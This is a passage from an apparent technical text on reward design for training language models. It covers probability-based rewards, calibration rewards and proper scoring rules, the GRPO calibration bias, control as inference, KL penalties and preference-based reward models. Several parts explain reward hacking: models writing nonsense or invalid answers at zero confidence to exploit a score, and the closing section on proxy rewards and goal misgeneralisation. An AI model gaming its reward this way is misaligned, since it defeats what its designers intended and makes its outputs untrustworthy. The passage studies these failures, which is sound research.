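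One unlikely token can affect the product of the probabilities much more than their mean. Suppose the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. The first token may be unlikely only because the model prefers a synonym, and long answers are more likely to contain such a token. The product is the more obvious choice because it is the chance that the model writes the reference answer word for word after a given piece of reasoning, so its average over many attempts equals the success rate under an exact-match checker. However, when Yu and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole sequence instead of the mean, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2%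 on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems.

The mean, however, can understate a large change in the decisive token, because most tokens of a long answer are easy to predict from the ones before. If nine of ten tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the mean rises only from 0.90 to 0.99.

Some reference answers are also easy to guess without any reasoning. Yu and colleagues compute the same mean with the reasoning left out, subtract it, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. If the reasoning raises the mean from 0.6 to 0.8, the reward is 0.2. The subtracted value is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in methods that compare those responses with each other. In these methods, only the clipping can change the advantages, because it gives a reward of 0 to all reasoning that made the reference answer less likely. Without the subtraction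 and clipping, accuracy was 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 points lower on Minerva.

They trained three models on general questions, 77,000 of them, with no mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

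For Qwen, a method with a separately trained verifier reached 52.0, and VeriFree, which uses the product and only short reference answers, reached 49.4.

RLPR probably leads partly because the rule-based verifier is weak on general questions. Yu and colleagues had people label responses and computed how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The rule-based verifier scored 0.95 in mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions. The trained verifier scored 0.69 on general questions, and probabilities from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters scored higher. The probabilities add less where rules already work well. Combining them with the rule-based reward on mathematical training data raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%.

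RLPR computes its reward with the parameters being trained, so each update also changes the reward function. Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning are also poor measures of correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found them badly inflated, because the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning and then writes it with near certainty, whether or not it is right. In RLPR, this would push the reward towards 1 if the reasoning ended in the reference answer and towards 0 otherwise, so the reward would rarely take intermediate values.

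### Success probabilities from classifiers and judges

A classifier or judge can estimate the probability of success without a reference answer. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) built a judge that assigns a probability to each option in a list without writing any text. They used its probabilities as the only reward for training a second model, the generator. The generator's share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%.

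Calibration alone does not make such a judge useful. A judge that gave every answer a probability of 0.37 would have been perfectly calibrated at the start of that run, but the generator would have learned nothing because every answer would have earned the same reward. Some miscalibration does no harm. If two answers have true success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and an overconfident judge gives them 0.9 and 0.7, the better answer still earns the higher reward.

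Errors in a judge's probabilities harm training when they differ between kinds of answer. Suppose a judge assigns fluent answers a 0.8 probability of being correct when 40% of them are, and plain answers a 0.6 probability when 60% of them are. Training on these probabilities makes the model more fluent and less accurate. This is a graded form of the problem in which policies learn to trigger false positives.

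Judges can also become less calibrated while becoming more accurate. The judge in *SanSi* applies the same layers several times before it answers. Between three and eight passes, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.082 to 0.093, because confidence kept rising after the answers had settled. Wording can affect a judge's answers too. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) cites a test of a commercial model of this type in which swapping the labels "yes" and "no" between two descriptions changed about half of the answers.

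### When it pays to abstain

A model that can accurately estimate its chance of answering correctly could abstain when that chance is low, but the usual reward doesn't encourage this. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model answers correctly with probability p, answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0, even if it is only 0.01.

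A penalty c for wrong answers changes this. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above 0 only if

p > c/(1 + c).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The designer can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only when p is above λ.

Such rewards can stop a model from improving early in training. If p is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the model does best by abstaining. Once it always abstains on that question, it produces no more correct answers to learn from, even if practice could have raised p to 0.9. Damani and colleagues also point out that with a single threshold, the model learns only whether its confidence is above or below that level.

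### Deriving the RLCR reward

Instead of choosing a threshold, the designer can ask the model to state its confidence q and pay for accuracy. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when q equals the true probability p. Not every plausible rule is proper. Paying q for a correct answer and 1 − q for a wrong one gives an average of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)q.

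With p = 0.6 this rises with q, so the model does best to claim complete certainty.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared error (q − r)², where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at q = p. As the only reward, however, it has a loophole. The term p(1 − p) is zero when an answer is certain to be wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

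Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the reward for correctness:

R = r − (q − r)².

The average reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to

E[R] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. This maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with p = 0.6 earns an average of 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1. An answer with p = 0.3 earns an average of at most 0.09.

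RLCR also amounts to an average over all abstention thresholds. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and abstaining earns 0, so that the threshold is t. A model that answers whenever t is below q and abstains otherwise earns, for a threshold drawn evenly between 0 and 1, half of

∫ 2(r − t) dt = 2rq − q², for t from 0 to q.

Because r² = r, this integral equals the RLCR reward. Stating q therefore earns the same reward, apart from the factor of 2, as deciding at every threshold at once whether to answer.

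### Brier and logarithmic scores

The logarithmic score gives a reward of ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but it does not combine well with a reward for correctness. The table shows the average total reward when the model states its true chance of success.

| Success probability p | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
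| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, if the probability p that a model's best answer is correct is less than about 65%, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range of p but never removes it, because near p = 0 the logarithmic penalty for uncertainty always grows faster than the expected reward for correctness. With the Brier score, a weight of 1 on correctness is just enough to remove it.

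Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, it did so on nearly every task, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. Under the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy with good calibration. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not resort to invalid answers in this way, so the loophole matters mainly where most answers are uncertain.

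Limiting the logarithm removes its extreme penalties but changes what the stated numbers mean. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10. They convert a rating v into the probability 0.1 + 0.08v, which keeps the score for each answer between −2.3 and −0.1. The best rating for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct is 7.5, and every answer with a chance of 90% or more should get a 10, so a 10 does not necessarily mean certainty.

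### A sampled reward with the Brier gradient

A model that chooses among fixed options can use its own probabilities as its stated confidence. Let πₐ be the probability that it gives to option a, and let yₐ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model samples an option a and receives

R = yₐ − πₐ,

which is correctness minus the probability of the sampled option. If the algorithm treats R as a fixed number, as REINFORCE does, the average update is

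Σ πₐ(yₐ − πₐ)∇ln πₐ = Σ (yₐ − πₐ)∇πₐ, summed over all options a,

because πₐ∇ln πₐ = ∇πₐ. The Brier score for several options is B = Σ (πₐ − yₐ)², and its gradient is

∇B = −2 Σ (yₐ − πₐ)∇πₐ.

The average update is therefore −½∇B, half a gradient descent step on the Brier score. If the outcome is random, yₐ averages to the true probability of option a, so the average update is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

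The proof requires that the algorithm not differentiate R. If it also differentiated the πₐ inside R, it would settle halfway between the true probabilities and equal ones. With two options and true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it would give 0.6 and 0.4. R also fails the test that ruled out the entropy bonus as a reward function, because the learner can change R by changing its own probabilities.

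Sampling is useful when the feedback shows only whether the chosen option was correct. If the feedback identifies the correct option, the learner can follow the Brier gradient directly. Antunes and colleagues recommend training on a proper scoring rule in that case, because it reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient without the variance.

### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that many were hard to answer with certainty. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The table includes averages over six other question sets not used in training.

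| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| 1-or-0 reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 54.0 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
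| RLCR with logarithmic score | 59.5 | 0.07 | 53.6 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with the 1-or-0 reward is biased in RLCR's favour, though, because the model trained on that reward had not been trained to state a confidence. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison, and its calibration error was much closer to RLCR's, but it requires a second large model. On mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the 1-or-0 reward alone, and accuracy was again nearly the same.

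Prompting a model to reason about its uncertainty explains only part of the gain. On HotpotQA, this prompting reduced the error of the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that reasoning had an error of 0.09.

A model can also have a low calibration error by coincidence. The model trained on the 1-or-0 reward stated a confidence of 85% to 100% for almost every answer. This roughly matched its 91% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where its error was 0.09 and RLCR's was 0.30. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, both models were right about 12% of the time. The first model's error there was 0.88 and RLCR's was 0.34, so RLCR was better calibrated but still far too confident.

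*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once, such as a list of possible diagnoses. Each answer has its own confidence, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a model gives tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3, and only tuberculosis is correct, the reward is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. On programming tasks, sets of answers from a model trained this way contained 1.38 correct programs on average, compared with 0.89 for separate samples from an RLCR model, and used about half as many tokens. In medical diagnosis, however, the model's first answer was correct 43% of the time instead of 55%.

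### GRPO and random outcomes

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that accurate probabilities receive the highest reward on average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can still train a model to state extreme probabilities when outcomes are random. In their experiments, the model states the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward is the logarithmic score for the outcome that occurred.

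The cause is the division by the group's standard deviation σ. Suppose that the true probability is 0.7 and that half of a group's responses say 0.7 and half say 0.8. All of them face the same outcome. If the event happens, 0.8 scores slightly better, and if it doesn't, 0.8 scores much worse:

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage of 0.8, without division | Advantage of 0.8, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
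| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.07 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −0.20 | −1 |
| Average | – | −0.014 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the average correctly favours 0.7. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the average then favours 0.8 because the event usually happens. In any group with two different predictions, the higher one gains on average if the true probability is above 0.5, and the lower one gains if it is below. Repeated updates therefore drive the predictions towards 1 or 0. The same argument holds for the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec computed a similar bias for that score but did not train a model with it.

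They first tested the algorithms on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene in real gene-editing experiments would strongly affect a given group of other genes.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: calibration error | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
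|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to predict 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available, in every category. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. Changing the clipping made almost no difference on the artificial data, so the division is the likely cause.

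The error in the gene experiments would probably have been smaller if training had stopped earlier. GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late point as the other algorithms to see where its predictions would settle.

Garg and colleagues avoided squared error because, they say, it often pushes ratings to the extremes. The division may also explain this effect. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it should not do this by itself. But they trained with GRPO, and every response in a group rated the same pair of answers. They do not report a run without the division. Damani and colleagues removed the division, so their calibration results for RLCR do not carry over to standard GRPO.

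## Rewards read as log-probabilities

An algorithm can also treat rewards as log-probabilities, so that the difference between two rewards determines the ratio of two probabilities. The size of the rewards then matters as well as their order. This idea underlies some exploration methods, a common penalty in language-model training and the usual way of fitting a reward model to human choices.

### Control as inference

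Control as inference treats the choice of an action as a question about probability: if everything went well, which action did the agent probably take? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives every step a binary variable O, where O = 1 means that the step was "optimal". Its probability is

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. Rewards must be 0 or less, because otherwise the probability could exceed 1. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this. It is harmless in Levine's derivation, where all attempts have the same length, but the trapdoor in the corridor showed that it can change the best policy when attempts can end early.

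Suppose two actions have rewards of 0 and −1, τ is 1, and the agent starts with no preference between the actions. The actions are optimal with probabilities 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. By Bayes' rule, if the step was optimal, the agent took the first action with probability 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

Over several steps, the probabilities of optimality multiply, so the rewards in the exponent add up. Let Q(s, a) be τ times the logarithm of the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given state s and action a. Let V(s) be the same quantity before the agent has chosen an action. Summing over the actions, and leaving out a constant that comes from their equal starting probabilities, gives

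V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

If nothing in the environment is random, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, without discounting and with a softened maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, the soft value at τ = 1 is 1.31, and the better action has a probability of 0.73. At τ = 0.1, the soft value is barely above 1, and that probability is above 0.9999. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) points out that the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning as τ approaches 0.

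The soft value can exceed the highest Q-value because it includes the policy's entropy. At τ = 1, the average Q-value of 0.73 and the entropy of 0.58 add up to 1.31. The agent therefore maximises expected return plus τ times the entropy of its choices, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that this approach postulates maximum entropy rather than deriving it from a more basic principle.

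The entropy term can change behaviour considerably. In cell 3 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, waiting loses the agent little reward and lets it choose again at the next step. At τ = 1, the best policy under this objective waits there 78% of the time, although the exit is one step away. At τ = 0.1 it waits 35% of the time, and at τ = 0.01 almost never.

### Over-optimism in random environments

When the next state is random, exact inference gives

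Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ ln E[exp(V(s′)/τ)].

The exponential gives far too much weight to good outcomes. Suppose τ is 1 and the agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of −1 and a coin toss that yields 0 or −10. The coin toss averages −5, but its Q-value is ln(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −0.69, which is higher than −1. The resulting policy chooses the coin toss 58% of the time.

The mistake comes from conditioning on success. If the agent took the gamble and the step was optimal, the probability that the coin landed on the good side is 0.99995. This inference about the past is correct, but the agent cannot make the coin land that way. As Levine puts it, the method essentially assumes that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its own actions.

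Variational inference repairs this. It replaces an exact distribution with the closest one from a restricted set, and here the restriction is that only the policy may change. The environment's probabilities stay as they are. For any policy π, the logarithm of the probability that all steps are optimal is at least

E[Σ (r/τ − ln π(a|s))], summed over the steps,

up to a constant. Multiplied by τ, this lower bound is expected reward plus τ times entropy, so maximising it is again maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The Q-value becomes

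Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

with an ordinary average over next states. The coin toss now has a Q-value of −5, and the agent takes it only 1.8% of the time.

### Why soft policies explore badly

The variational version handles known randomness correctly, but it doesn't account for what the agent has yet to learn. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show this with a bandit that has one unknown action. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. All the others give 0.999. Trying the second action once would reveal its reward, and if that is 2, the agent can get 2 every time afterward.

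A soft policy uses only the expected reward of the second action, which is 0. With 100 actions, it chooses that action about once in 270 pulls at τ = 1 and about once in 2.2 million at τ = 0.1. Under the agent's beliefs, the second action has a 50% chance of being the best, so the framework's "probability of optimality" is not the probability that an action is optimal.

The expected regret is 1.5 for the best possible strategy, 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, the remedy that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend. Soft Q-learning's expected regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. K-learning averages exp(Q/τ) over the agent's beliefs about Q. For the second action at τ = 0.1, this average is (e²⁰ + e⁻²⁰)/2, which is so large that the agent chooses the action 99% of the time. The same formula was over-optimistic about the coin toss, but optimism is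 useful here because trying an unknown action gives the agent information it can use again, while tossing a fair coin doesn't help it predict the next toss.

The problem is worse when useful information is several steps away. In an example from *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023), an agent walks along a chain of states, receives a tiny negative reward at each step and can leave at any point. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1, which the agent considers equally likely. Soft Q-learning leaves with a probability of about one half in each state, so with 20 states it needs roughly half a million attempts to reach the end. Thompson sampling needs two attempts on average, because it keeps one sampled belief for the whole attempt. The paper's method approximates the true probability that the best policy visits each state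 and takes each action, and it reaches the end on the first attempt.

O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that soft methods can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty, but they object to treating these methods as inference about an unknown environment. Later work has tried to account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment. For example, *EUBRL* (2025) makes optimality depend on this uncertainty, so that the agent explores more where it knows less.

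### The best policy under a KL penalty

In language-model training, the starting model takes the place of the equal starting probabilities. The KL divergence of a policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

It is 0 if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength β, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β Σ π(y) ln[π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/π(y)].

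Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

which is a probability distribution because the division by Z makes it add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. If π₀ gives every response the same probability, the penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a verifier.

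If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β). The table shows the effect on a model that answers a question correctly 1% or 20% of the time before training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Penalty strength β | Factor for the odds | Success probability, starting from 1% | Success probability, starting from 20% |
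|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.98% |

Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10. Without a penalty, this rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged. The earlier GRPO example with a KL penalty rose from 20% to 68% at β = 1, rather than to 40%, because GRPO widened the gap between rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation, which was below 1. Adding a constant to every response's reward still has no effect, because Z absorbs it.

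Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. They argue that the KL penalty is essential because the best policy without it produces only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. The penalty preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded responses. For example, if a model originally gave one correct answer 6% of the time and another 2%, the first remains three times as common.

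Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because training without the KL penalty degrades the model while other ways of approaching a target distribution work well. This is too strong as a general claim, since the Qwen model trained on Python problems with unit tests improved without the penalty. But their argument concerns the best policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach. They are also right that the penalised objective is an unusual kind of reward. It can be written as the expected value of r − β ln(π/π₀), but the learner can change this reward by changing its own probabilities, as it can with an entropy bonus.

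They also note that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human preferences, which their view did not yet explain. The formula for π* gives this relation when rewards under the starting policy follow a normal distribution with variance v. The best policy then raises the average reward by v/β at a KL divergence of v/(2β²), so the gain is √(2v × KL). Real training may not pass through the best policy for each β, so this is at most part of the explanation.

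### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give each a number. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

In the model of imperfect human choices mentioned earlier, the difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. If the first option's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time.

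A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Researchers fit it as follows:

1. Sample two responses to the same prompt.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Compute the model's reward for each response and, from the difference, the probability of the person's choice.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

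Suppose eight of ten people prefer response A to response B. If the two rewards are equal, each vote for A pushes the difference (A's reward minus B's) up with a strength of 0.5, and each vote for B pushes it down with the same strength, so the difference grows. When it reaches ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A. The eight votes then push up with a strength of 0.2 each and the two votes push down with 0.8 each, so they balance.

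The formula for π* allows researchers to skip the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The result also depends strongly on β. In the example, an 80% preference for A multiplies its odds against B by 4 at β = 1, and by 4¹⁰, or about a million, at β = 0.1. A small β magnifies reward errors too, which contributes to the over-optimisation discussed in the next section. At β = 0.1, a reward that is too high by 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by an extra factor of 148.

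### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the data supervise only the differences between rewards. So if an answer about cooking gets a reward of 3 and an answer about law gets 2, the cooking answer isn't necessarily better. This arbitrary constant cancels in GRPO and under a KL penalty, but it prevents designers from setting one minimum score for all prompts.

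The scale of the rewards depends on how consistently people choose. If all ten people prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, from 0.13 at a difference of 2 to 0.007 at a difference of 5, so no finite difference fits best. Consistency also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. A visible spelling mistake that 95% of people reject creates a difference of 2.9, while a subtle factual error that only 60% reject creates a difference of 0.4. Training with a KL penalty would then discourage the spelling mistake much more strongly than the factual error.

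For tasks with several steps, researchers also have to assume which quantity people compare. The usual assumption is that people prefer the piece of behaviour with the higher sum of rewards. In the corridor, stepping forward from cell 1 and waiting there both earn 0, so this assumption predicts an even split, although most people would prefer the step forward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people compare regret, which here is the expected return lost relative to the best actions. Regret is 0 for stepping forward and 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081 for waiting.

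Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct set of best policies. Comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to do so, for example when choices contain no randomness or each piece of behaviour is a single step. In a grid-world task, assuming regret also predicted people's choices better than assuming summed rewards, and led to better policies. The regret assumption requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder where they lack expertise. The two assumptions give the same predictions when people compare two complete responses to the same prompt and each response is treated as one action.

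### Reward models that output distributions

A single number also hides disagreement. Suppose half of all readers would rate a joke 9 out of 10 and the other half 3, while everyone would rate a plain answer 6. Half of readers would prefer the joke and half the plain answer, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to output a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is the chance that its rating is higher, which is the sum of the probabilities of every pair of ratings where that is true. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. That curve has the same width for every response, while the new model can learn a different width for each.

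The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks for reward models, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. However, the Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four, by 68.3% to 63.9% and 66.7% to 66.1%. The two models also started from different language models, so the results don't isolate the benefit of predicting a distribution.

Comparisons alone do little to determine what the ratings mean, because many pairs of distributions imply the same preference. Training also pushes the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the other towards the bottom, so a narrow distribution may reflect the training method more than real agreement. To give the scale a fixed meaning, the researchers labelled some responses as good, normal or bad and trained the model to keep its ratings within the matching part of the range. This lowered the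 32-billion-parameter model's average by only 0.3 points. The labels are meant to make scores comparable across prompts, but benchmarks that test only the order of responses can't measure whether they do.

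## Rewards that miss the designer's aim

Training can produce unwanted behaviour even when the program that computes the reward works as written. The reward may measure the wrong thing, or it may be right but the agent learns something else that earned the same reward during training.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver parcels to the right houses. If the reward counts every parcel the robot puts down, the robot may learn to pick up and put down the same parcel all day. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and the fault lies in the reward. If the reward counts only correct deliveries but every house in the training area has a blue door, the robot may learn to take parcels to blue doors, and in another street it will deliver to the wrong houses. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. One can tell the two failures apart by computing the reward for the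 unwanted behaviour, which is high in the first case and low in the second.

### When two rewards can disagree

A reward that only approximates the intended one is a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy according to the proxy could make it worse according to the intended reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

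J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. A tie under either function doesn't count as a disagreement.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room. The table covers only cases where the robot makes a definite choice of which rooms to clean.

| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable | Choice that the proxy ranks too high |
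|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone, over the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom, over the kitchen alone |

Leaving out a room or ignoring differences between rooms is sometimes harmless, but small changes in the numbers can make it harmful.

The harmless cases disappear if the robot can also choose at random. In the first row, the proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 under both functions. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the intended reward, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

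The proof that this happens almost everywhere uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. In the cleaning example, the weights are the probabilities of cleaning each room. Suppose a policy cleans each room with probability 0.5. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy return by 0.1 and reduces the intended return by 0.1. In general, each reward function has one direction of change in which its return rises fastest. If these directions differ for two functions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. That step is always possible from a policy that gives every action a positive probability, because such a policy can be changed slightly in any direction.

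The only exceptions are when the two functions rank all policies in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception, but the theorem includes both. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because these sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. But for a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

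The theorem doesn't support the second half of Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Suppose the intended rewards for the three rooms are all 1 and the proxy gives the kitchen 0.99. The pair is hackable, yet the best policy under the proxy cleans all three rooms, as the designer wanted. Hackability means that a harmful change exists, but training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that some disagreements matter little. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it isn't a serious problem that its reward would rank that solution too low.

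Experiments give a better idea of how often the harm occurs. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and others, who wrote faulty proxy rewards for several environments and found that training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The definition can also give a more modest guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. If the pair of rewards is unhackable on that set, a switch between the policies that raises the repaired reward can't lower the intended one.

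### The over-optimisation curve

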